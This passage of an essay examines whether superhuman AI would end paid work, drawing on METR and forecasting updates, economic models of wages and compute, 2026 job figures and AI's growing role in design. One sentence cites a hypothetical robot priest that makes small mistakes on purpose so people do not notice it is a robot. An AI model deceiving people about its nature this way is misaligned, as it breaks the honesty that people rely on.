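### Why a speed-up is not yet an explosion

If the pace of AI progress doubled once and then held steady, the designer's ten-year plan would have to fit into five years. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep doubling, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. METR's estimate compares only the average rates before and after October 2025, so it cannot show whether the pace is still rising.

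Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Since training compute has not accelerated, software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root example, researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. They have also used up the easier ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve.

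Researchers who use AI to do ten days' work in a day have made overall progress only about twice as fast. This supports both sides of the argument. AI is already doing a surprising amount of research, but most of the extra work doesn't make models improve faster. AI also has to keep getting better at research just to maintain the new pace, because the next improvements will be harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough for progress to accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. The new evidence makes the first link look much stronger than Davidson had thought. It also counts against the view that the supply of chips limits progress, since the pace of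 progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in chips. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some improvements may only work in larger models than companies can afford to train. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", and expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

Full automation hasn't happened yet either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The model with k and b assumes AI does this work too.

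### The shortened forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind more than most. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had at first run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved.

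After METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of this speedup by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

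They use several methods, most of which agree fairly well. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, without assuming that progress accelerates any further. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. A full model that includes the feedback loop gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they used separate data. If that data overstates the speed-up, several of the forecasts would be too early. The group has also revised its dates this far within three months, and it may have to revise them again, in either direction.

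The term "superhuman AI researcher" is also narrower than it sounds. It describes the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the human obsolescence test's terms, S(A) would be greater than S(H), but human researchers might still add something to the AI's work.

The forecast about beating top experts is more directly relevant to the designer because it comes close to premise 4. Lifland and colleagues describe such an AI as able to automate all white-collar work. If they are right, the friend's "few years" could be closer to one, although firms may adopt the technology much more slowly than laboratories build it. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and an employer's decision also depends on what AI costs and what else people could be doing.

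## Whether being outperformed at everything ends paid work

Premise 5 of the intelligence-gap argument is that nobody needs a worker whom something else outperforms at everything. But employers pay such workers every day. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital still needs a paid secretary, even one who is worse at both surgery and typing, because typing would take up time the surgeon could spend operating.

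David Ricardo explained this in 1817 in his work on trade between countries. A producer has an absolute advantage in something if it can make more of it than another producer can from the same input, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things to make it. The surgeon has an absolute advantage in both surgery and typing, but the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing, because the hospital loses so little surgery when the secretary types. If premise 4 is true, AI will have an absolute advantage in every job, but it can't have a comparative advantage in every job, because the better it is at one job relative to another, the more of the first it gives up by doing the second.

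### Smith's argument from scarce compute

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. The surgeon needs a secretary because the surgeon can't be copied. AI is easy to copy, but every copy needs compute, and the supply of compute at any given moment is limited. A company that gives a task to an AI therefore uses compute that could have earned money elsewhere, while a person doing the same task needs none.

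In Smith's example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so the human doctor gets the appointment.

Whether human doctors keep paid work depends heavily on the price of compute. Suppose so many data centres open that the computing power for an appointment costs $700 instead of $2,000. A patient who pays $700 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 comes out $300 ahead, while a free appointment with a human doctor would leave the patient only $200 ahead. Ricardo's reasoning also assumes that enough of the worse work can replace the better, as enough slow typing can replace fast typing, but five mediocre diagnoses may not be able to replace one excellent one.

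### A worked example

Even where worse work can substitute for better work, comparative advantage may support only a very low wage. Suppose that AI and a person can both produce designs and reports of equal quality.

| | AI, in one hour of compute | Person, in one hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 100 | 1 |
| Reports | 200 | 1 |
| Reports given up for each design | 2 | 1 |
| Designs given up for each report | ½ | 1 |

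The AI has an absolute advantage in both reports and designs. The person has the comparative advantage in designs, because the person gives up one report to make a design, while the AI gives up two.

A firm can gain by employing human designers even if AI designs a hundred times as fast. Suppose the firm has 10 hours of compute and 100 hours of human work, and its customers want 100 designs and as many reports as possible. If AI makes the designs, they take one hour. AI can then write 1,800 reports in the other nine hours while people write another 100, for a total of 1,900. If people make the designs instead, AI can spend all ten hours on reports and write 2,000, which is 100 more.

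But it won't pay them more than AI would charge for the same designs. AI makes one design in 0.01 hours, so the most that an hour of the person's work can be worth is

$$\text{maximum hourly wage} = 0.01 \times \text{price of an hour of compute}$$

The person can earn at most $0.10 an hour if an hour of compute costs $10, and at most $100 if it costs $10,000. They have the comparative advantage in designs at either price, which gives them a role but doesn't guarantee a living wage.

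The price of compute depends in turn on what else people will pay AI to do. An hour of compute can cost $10,000 only if buyers will pay $50 for each of the 200 reports it could produce. If new data centres produced so many reports that the price fell to five cents each, compute would cost $10 an hour, and the designer's maximum wage would fall a thousandfold.

Smith responds to people who expect compute to become that cheap by arguing that more AI makes society richer, a richer society spends more, and the value of AI's best uses therefore keeps rising without limit. The first two steps are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Total spending on compute can rise while the price per unit falls, as has happened with transistors for decades. The wage in the example depends on the price per unit.

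When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only called such a future possible, and only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Energy does not meet that condition, because people need it too. If companies could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might outbid households for fuel and even food. Smith thinks expanding compute that freely would be hard in practice, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. He still favours some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

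### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages would end up if compute kept growing. His two main assumptions are that the supply of compute grows without limit and that some finite amount of it can do any kind of work people do, including physical and social work. The second assumption requires much more than matching the median human at most cognitive tasks.

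Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that an economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods or advancing science. If the amount of this work stayed fixed, its value would rise without limit. Supplementary work, which he called accessory work in an earlier draft, can stay fixed without limiting growth. His examples include hospitality, literature, design, customer support, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

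In the model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AI grew all the food and people made all the deliveries, food would pile up in warehouses as compute increased, because the number of deliveries would stay the same. The economy would then gain by moving some AI into deliveries. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which does not require both sides to specialise. If one side is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. Likewise, in the design example, if AI makes some of the designs as well as the reports, a person who designs for an hour earns exactly what 0.01 hours of compute would cost.

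When all work is bottleneck work, total output takes a simple form:

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

- Y is the economy's output.
- Q is the total amount of compute.
- H is the amount of compute it would take to replace everybody's work.
- A is the output that one extra unit of compute produces.

Each person's wage is A times the compute needed to replace them in the most computationally demanding work they can do. Labour's share of all income is H/(Q+H). If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, they receive 1%. Their wages are the same in both cases, but the economy is 50 times as large in the second, and nearly all the growth has gone to the computers' owners. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that computers could eventually perform 10^54. All human brains together perform about 10^28, so labour's share would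 be practically zero.

People might keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". People would keep these jobs because so many workers are available that the pay is too low to make it worth using compute instead. If the pay rose above the cost of the compute, AI would take over, which should worry anyone who hopes to live on this work.

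That cost could also fall a long way. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually settles at some level above zero, but nobody knows what that level is. In *Transformative AI Changes the Future of Work and Firms*, Jakob Nielsen (2025) explained Restrepo's model to designers and cited Grok 4 Fast, which arrived about ten weeks after Grok 4, was about as good, and cost a fifteenth as much per token. If a person's pay depends on the cost of running an AI that does the same job, a few price cuts like that one would reduce it to very little.

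### Whether workers would still be better off

Restrepo nevertheless shows that, under his assumptions, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. The design example shows how this can be true even at ten cents an hour. Without AI, a person can produce one design or one report in an hour. With AI, the person can sell the design for ten cents and buy two reports at five cents each. If wages fell below what people could produce without AGI, some could set up a zone without it and work as before.

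But people need food and housing as well as reports, and a wage of ten cents an hour would leave them destitute if rent and food still cost what they did in 2026. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and it would have to compete for them with companies that want to build data centres. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to help increase the supply of many of them.

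Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one in which computers do no work, but workers in 2026 already benefit from partial automation, and full automation could leave them worse off than they are now. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI have improved faster. Slower growth in compute would help workers by keeping compute expensive for longer.

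The transition also matters. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, AI takes over tasks one after another, workers have time to move to other work, and total wages rise throughout. If companies have plenty of compute and are waiting for better software, AI takes over a task as soon as somebody works out how to automate it, and people who do that task may lose a large part of their pay at once. When the last task that uses a particular skill is automated, pay for workers with that skill is certain to drop, because until then only they could do it. Smith worries that work could shift to AI and then back to people. AI might replace doctors for ten years and then become too valuable elsewhere, after the medical schools had closed.

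### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Restrepo is mainly concerned with the end state. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate the years before it. They divide work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing each takes. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The main unknown is whether there is a hardest task. If there is a limit to what a human brain can do, machines eventually pass it and can do everything. If there is always a harder task, people never run out of work that only they can do.

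| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

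Workers do best with business as usual, the scenario in which the economy grows most slowly. Output grows by about 2% a year in that scenario and eventually by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. As long as people are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do, those tasks limit total output and workers earn a premium. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of machines and other capital for every unit of labour. With that ratio, if machines could do 82% of tasks, each of those tasks would get about as much capital as each remaining task would get labour. Above that share, there are too many people for the human-only tasks. Some have to do work that machines can also do, and competition lowers everyone's pay to the return on a unit of capital.

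Investment can delay this. With 99 units of capital for each unit of labour, the premium would last until machines could do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the bout-of-automation scenario, investment falls behind at first and catches up later, but a recovery after nine years would be little help to someone planning the next ten.

Smith points out that the good and bad outcomes differ only in whether a few tasks remain that nobody can automate. Korinek and Suh's results also depend on other assumptions. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even with business as usual, and labour loses its premium after 25 years. If AI speeds up research instead, wages can rise without limit. They expect both forces to operate but do not combine them in one model.

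### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance that human wages will fall too low to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He begins with a textbook model of the economy:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}, \qquad \text{wage} = a A L^{a-1} K^{b}$$

Here L is the number of workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. If AGI can replace people completely, each new copy counts as another worker. In an example where a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the remaining 0.1 represents land. If the number of workers grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, because the amount of land stays fixed. Technology would then have to improve by 26% to return wages to their original level.

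Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, every extra copy of AGI pushes wages down. Population growth also pushed wages down before the Industrial Revolution, but they stopped falling when people could no longer afford to feed children. AGI doesn't need food, so wages could keep falling until they only covered the cost of running it.

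The economist Philip Trammell shows that full automation does not lower wages by itself. He argues that employers might still hire people even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because a kilowatt-hour that can do a day's work becomes very valuable, and its price may rise to match. In the design example, compute would then cost $10,000 an hour instead of $10. If everything in the economy can double, including land and natural resources, adding robots is like adding people along with everything they need to work, so wages need not fall.

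Trammell has to add a further assumption to get falling wages. One option is to assume, as in Barnett's case, that natural resources are scarce enough for robots to crowd people out. Another is to assume that investors stop paying for the things that make human workers productive. If a dollar spent on a data centre earns more than a dollar spent on an office, companies will eventually build only the most essential offices, and wages could fall towards zero even if land is plentiful. Trammell also criticises Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low wages would settle after full automation, because it depends on a mathematical choice with no particular justification.

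Trammell and Barnett disagree less about the theory than about how soon natural resources would become a serious constraint. Natural resources account for only a small share of income today, so Trammell treats them as a minor factor while the economy resembles the present one. Barnett's case is strong over centuries but much weaker over 20 years, the period that matters to someone choosing a career. He makes clear that his figure of one in three for that period is a guess.

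### The comparison with horses

Economists worried about wages usually compare people with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, trace the comparison to the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Demand for horses kept growing in those years even as railways and the telegraph arrived and took over some of their work. Then engines replaced horses in cities and on farms, and by 1960 most were gone.

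Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses horses to answer Smith directly. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in some kinds of work, but engines destroyed most of horses' economic value anyway. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade at a given moment, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side's earnings will not fall as the stronger side improves. Smith accepts that horses are the most worrying case. He argues that they disappeared because the land under their stables and their caretakers' time had become more valuable for other purposes.

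*You are not a horse* objects that comparing people to horses assumes AI will be a perfect substitute for people, and that the comparison depends entirely on this assumption. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison as a forecast for AI in 2026, whose abilities are still very uneven, but it doesn't answer the intelligence-gap argument, because premise 4 is that AI will be better at everything. If so, people would be at least as replaceable as horses were, except where a buyer specifically wants a human.

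People can also do more than horses could about being replaced. A horse owned nothing, so once its work was worth less than its feed, its survival depended on its owner's affection. Many people own homes, savings or shares. They also vote, and Brynjolfsson (2017) adds in slides about the comparison that "humans can revolt". These differences are good reasons to expect that people will not share the fate of horses, but much weaker reasons to expect that they will still have jobs, since voters could support themselves with pensions and taxes on AI.

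### Work that AI can't or may not do

People would keep well-paid work if AI never learned to do something that the rest of the economy depended on. This is why wages rise indefinitely in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. But this argument disputes premise 4, since it denies that AI will do every task better. The remaining work might also help very few people. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group who can still do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else earns no more than it would cost to use a machine.

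Some customers specifically want a human to do the work. Korinek mentions footballers, ballerinas, priests and therapists who have felt pain themselves. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what the audience pays for. If they are right, Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply to such work. Compute can't supply a human marathon runner, so the price of compute can't cap the runner's pay. People who grew rich from AI could spend more and more on human company and performance, and labour's share of income would not have to fall to zero.

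Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from the best medical care in the world because it lacked a human touch. Korinek expects that as AI improves, customers will have to give up more quality each time they insist on a person. In an earlier paper that Korinek and Suh cite, Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that makes small mistakes on purpose so that nobody notices it is a robot. The preference will probably last longest where people value the human effort itself, as in a marathon, and fade sooner where they mainly want a result. Even a lasting preference does not guarantee many jobs, since a billion viewers can watch the same 22 footballers. Therapy and childcare need many more workers, so the future of this kind of work depends mostly on face-to-face services.

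Governments could also reserve jobs for people. Many places already require judges and company officers to be human, and the law requires human doctors and lawyers for many services. Korinek expects some professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice unchanged because their edits would make it worse. A reserved job pays a salary for as long as the rule lasts, but the case for changing the rule gets stronger whenever a human judge makes a mistake that an AI would have avoided.

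Korinek and Suh calculated the cost of protecting wages permanently. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for about 14 years and then slows it down. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but grows every year, until the economy is giving up almost all the output it could have had. Smith's limit on data centres would instead protect wages by keeping compute scarce and therefore expensive. In the design example, a law that kept the price of compute at $10,000 an hour would protect the designer's $100 at the expense of everyone who wanted cheap reports.

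### Income from ownership

Wages matter less to people who have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because they will also earn money from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so it has an interest in this being true, but their reasoning does not depend on their motives. Trammell also expects most people's incomes to come eventually from investments or redistribution.

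In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, capital earns about 40% a year after wear and tear. At that rate, someone with $50,000 of savings would receive $20,000 a year, possibly enough to live on, while someone with no savings would receive nothing. The 40% comes from a simplified model and is not a forecast. But in any economy where AI does the work, small differences in what people own at the start could become large differences in income.

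Governments could reduce these differences. Korinek suggests giving displaced workers a small part of the rapidly growing output, and Restrepo mentions treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier after full automation, because high taxes can discourage people, but not robots, from working. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. Pay might then no longer match what workers contribute, and people might need redistribution to get by. But the owners could use their power to block it, and strikes would no longer give workers leverage. Income from ownership is the best protection against poverty if premise 4 comes true, but it wouldn't preserve paid work.

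### Job figures from late 2026

The American labour market of 2026 doesn't look like any of the collapses in these models. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's December article *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, also from December, reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month.

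Layoffs may be the wrong measure of lost jobs. In November, the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs* covered a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributes the gap to companies not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

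Neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI. Because investors prefer hearing about AI to hearing about falling sales, a company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Another may stop hiring because of AI and never say so. The white-collar gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their old pace, but higher interest rates or too much hiring just after the pandemic could also have slowed that growth.

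Even perfect data on AI's effects so far would not settle a claim about superintelligence, because Premise 5 is about workers whom AI outperforms at everything, and in 2026 people still do many things better. While that remains true, the models allow for a healthy labour market. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first and collapse later, so low unemployment in 2026 fits that scenario as well as it fits business as usual. Similarly, a count of American horses in 1900 would have given no sign that their numbers would later fall.

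Bad figures wouldn't settle the question any more than good ones would. If AI caused the whole white-collar gap, that would show only that it can displace office workers, not that they will have nowhere else to go. The pay of people in jobs that AI can already do from start to finish would be more informative. If Restrepo is right, their pay should follow the cost of running the AI, even while unemployment stays low.

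## What would happen to design work

AI in 2026 can't do a designer's job from start to finish, and some designers think it never will, because the job includes deciding what should exist and for whom. This makes design a hard test for the intelligence-gap argument. Unlike the correctness of a proof, the quality of a design depends on who uses it. A ticket machine that suits daily commuters may confuse tourists, and skill at building ticket machines isn't enough to decide which group the station should put first.

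Design work has roughly five steps, though designers often go back and repeat some of them:

1. Find out what people need.
2. Set the goal, including whom to serve and what to give up for it.
3. Generate options.
4. Judge the options.
5. Produce the result.

A designer who plans to direct AI accepts that AI will generate the options and produce the result. This plan depends on someone still paying people to set goals, judge the work, and perhaps do the research.

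### Research, options and production

AI is now useful for asking people what they need. Jakob Nielsen reported in November 2026 that it conducts interviews, sorts every answer by theme and counts how many people raised each theme, so companies can afford to analyse answers to open-ended questions. AI is much worse at simulating interviewees, and Nielsen wrote the same month that these "synthetic users" could replace real ones only in pilot tests.

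A superintelligence might learn to imitate a patient or a commuter convincingly, but it would have little need to, because it could interview thousands of real ones in one afternoon. If it stayed bad at imitating people, they would still take part in research, but only as subjects.

Design options have become easy to produce. Nielsen (2025) described interfaces that Google's Gemini 3 Pro designs for individual users on the spot. Users preferred them to ordinary websites 90% of the time, though human designers still did better. Google and its competitors have released stronger models in the year since.

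People also give AI much larger pieces of production work than before. Nielsen cites a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which found that the share of individual users who gave it a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These figures are based on what users requested, whether or not Codex succeeded.

If AI can't form new concepts, people might keep a role in generating options by supplying the rare idea that creates a new kind of product. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that it can't, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. They think it highly improbable that a current model trained only on what people knew before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. But most design briefs don't need such an idea. A booking page, for example, combines calendars, forms and reminders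 that designers already know.

### Tests of AI's judgment

Several researchers have compared AI with experts at heuristic evaluation, in which an evaluator checks an interface against a list of usability principles and notes any violations. Nielsen developed the method with Rolf Molich around 1990. A single evaluator typically finds 20% to 50% of the problems, so the usual advice is to use three to five evaluators.

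Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, gave GPT-4 screenshots of two apps. It found 73% and 77% of the usability problems, while five experienced practitioners together found 57% and 63%. The practitioners' performance fell from one task to the next, while the model's did not. But the model misinterpreted some controls and was weak at finding problems that involve several screens, such as a button whose name changes between screens.

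Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots of a public website about mining, and it found only 21.2% of the 66 problems that three experts had found. The scoring explains part of the difference. They measured the model against the experts' own list, so the experts could not miss anything. The model also found 27 problems that the experts had not listed. On the combined list of 93, the experts found 71% and the model 44%, a smaller but still clear lead for the experts. About a quarter of the model's reports were false alarms, some of them about interactions that a still image cannot show.

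Finding problems is also easier than ranking them. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt (2025) had GPT-4o evaluate each of 30 websites three times. The model was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how serious it was. A team with time to fix only five of fifty problems needs to know which are most serious.

All three studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so current models can probably do better. Nielsen suspects that AI's skill at this work grows exponentially. His evidence comes from the Baymard Institute, which studies online shops and sells a tool that reviews them automatically. Baymard adds one of its 769 guidelines to the tool only once the tool agrees with Baymard's human auditors at least 95% of the time. The tool covered 39 guidelines in May 2025 and 154 in January 2026, doubling about every four months. At that pace, Nielsen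 calculated, it would cover all of them by about 1 December 2026. By late May it had reached 346, roughly on schedule.

But the count is weak evidence of AI's judgment. Holst (2025) explains in *AI Heuristic UX Evaluations with a 95% Accuracy Rate (Human-Level Accuracy)* that generative AI only identifies which pattern a page uses, for example whether a filter has checkboxes or links. It usually chooses from two to ten answers that Baymard's experts wrote in advance. Research done by people determines whether the pattern is good, and staff spent eight years linking the findings to more than 8,000 interface components. The count's growth has also been uneven. Holst (2026) wrote in *2026 Progress* in February that the tool had become five times as thorough in four months, which implies that it had hardly grown in the months before that. The count may partly reflect how fast Baymard builds its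 product.

Nielsen and Holst also disagree about how much human work it takes to check AI. Nielsen would accept a tool that is right only 80% of the time, because an expert with a list of suspected problems can quickly dismiss the false ones. Holst, whose company profits from customers' distrust of less accurate tools, replies that checking the list takes as long as reviewing the site from scratch. One expert can supervise a great deal of AI work if Nielsen is right, but if Holst is, companies will need almost as many experts as before until AI makes so few mistakes that nobody has to check it.

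Nielsen (2025), in *Estimating AI's Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods*, called for a better test. Researchers would build a prototype and keep it off the open internet so that no AI could train on it. At least ten experts would evaluate it, and at least twenty users would try it. Every year, the best AI models would evaluate the same prototype, and researchers would score them on how many problems they found, how many false alarms they raised, how well they ranked the problems and how useful their advice was.

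He guessed that AI would improve fastest at interviews and other language work, more slowly at designing solutions and judging usability, and slowest at simulating user behavior in detail. What he reported in November 2026 about interviews and synthetic users fits the fastest and slowest parts of this forecast. His benchmark would not measure how well AI sets goals, because it starts from a prototype that somebody has already decided to build.

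### Nielsen's forecasts

Nielsen has revised his view of what will be left for designers several times. In February 2025, he predicted in *Hello AI Agents* that interface design would end because people would send AI agents to websites instead of visiting them. In May, in *No More User Interface?*, he again expected agents to become the only way people use digital products. That article gives no date, but a post of his quoted in Briefly's *The End of the User Interface?* mentions 2030 and says there will be no interface design once superintelligence arrives. By August, he had softened the claim slightly. He now expected agents to need interfaces too, but thought that only a handful of companies would make agents and that only those companies would need interface designers.

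He did not expect design as a whole to end. He distinguished the user interface (UI), which people see and click, from the user experience (UX), which includes everything that happens when they use a product. In the May article, he expected designers to write rules for agents, such as how much money an agent may spend, when it must ask permission and how a person can undo its actions.

In June 2025 he advised designers to develop judgment, agency (deciding what to do without waiting for instructions) and persuasion. He has since conceded judgment to AI. He kept persuasion because, he argues, people respond to a living person in the room, even though AI already writes more persuasive text than people do.

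Nielsen's fullest account of the work that would remain is his 2026 essay *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*. He points out that a prompt is only a first attempt to say what someone wants. The full intent includes the trade-offs the person would accept, the risks they would tolerate and the failures they could not forgive. Designers would work out this intent and express it in a form AI agents can follow. He also divides judgment into taste, which picks the best version of something, and opinion, which decides what deserves people's time. He expects AI to take over taste and people to keep opinion. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) similarly advises designers to move from drawing visible interfaces to guiding AI that acts on people's intentions.

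These views are partly compatible. Screens could disappear while somebody still decides how agents should behave, and Nielsen openly changed his mind about judgment. But in February 2026, he also predicted that AI would be better than the best designers at every aspect of UX design and research by 2030 at the latest. That would include working out what users really intend and writing rules for agents, so if he is right, these tasks will give designers work only during the transition. Opinion might last longer, because he defines it by people's values rather than their skill.

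Nielsen says that UX is not a doomed career, but he also expects each of the best designers to do the work of a 100-person department. Both could be true, since a profession can survive while most of its members lose their jobs, as farming did. If designers became that productive, the number of jobs would stay the same only if companies wanted a hundred times as much design. They may well want more once it is cheap, but Nielsen gives no reason to expect that much more.

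### Hiring and daily work so far

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows a change in what designers do more clearly than a change in how many have jobs. In the survey of 217 designers that Nielsen reported, 71% spent significantly more time evaluating and filtering AI's output than creating original work, as did 91% of the advanced AI users among them. Some Spanish-speaking designers complained that clients now make a crude draft with AI and hire a designer only to clean it up, which they found humiliating. These clients had taken over setting the goal and choosing an option, the steps that designers hoped to keep.

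The evidence on hiring is thin. According to uxdigest, a channel that collects design articles, a report on the state of UX in 2026 by the Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy Nielsen co-founded, describes a field that has stabilised after layoffs. This is a general impression rather than a count of vacancies, and a stable total could also hide a fall in openings for beginners, who used to learn the trade by drawing screens. The shortfall of 1.5 million American white-collar jobs covers all office work, so it does not show what happened to designers.

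Employers may also take a while to find out whether they can manage without designers. Knowledge at Wharton warns that the harm from not understanding users usually appears later, when customers distrust the product, stop using it or flood the support line. A company that dismissed its designers in 2026 might look efficient for a year and then start hiring again, though by then it might use AI instead.

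### Designers' objections

Designers had criticized Nielsen's forecasts before he announced the end of the interface. In an earlier article, he argued that accessibility (making products usable for disabled people) had failed and that AI should instead generate a different interface for each user. Matt May replied in *We need to talk about Jakob* that this gave executives an excuse to postpone accessibility work while waiting for a future that may never arrive. *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, on hidde.blog, objected that there was no evidence that users wanted such interfaces or that the technology could produce them.

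The Gemini results have since provided some evidence on both points, but that evidence is about users in general, and disabled users may have different needs. May's objection would hold even if Nielsen turned out to be right about the technology, because an agent that arrives in 2030 doesn't help a blind patient who can't book an appointment in 2026.

Sarah Gibbons and Kate Moran of the Nielsen Norman Group also expect agents to use software, but alongside people rather than instead of them. According to thehuman2ai's *Nielsen Norman Group* (2026), they note that some agents navigate a website by reading its accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers also provide to blind people's screen readers. Accessibility work can therefore help agents as well as people, so the arrival of agents is a poor reason to abandon it.

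Other designers defend human judgment. Conffab's *Most AI Products Aren’t Very Good (Yet)* summarises a talk in which a designer compared a landing page that Claude had made in one attempt with one that a person had refined. She argued that AI can generate many options but can't decide which is worth choosing. A reader who runs creative organisations told Nielsen that more computing power can't replace "having been wrong in rooms where it cost you something". Painful mistakes do teach people judgment, which is a reason for clients to trust an experienced designer. It is a weaker reason to think that AI can't learn to choose well, because an AI could learn from the records of far more failed products than anyone could live through.

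### Who can say what people want

Even if AI becomes better than people at all five steps, it may seem that people still have to set the goal, because only they can say what they want. Genewein and colleagues rely on a version of this point when they deny that a superintelligence would make humans obsolete.

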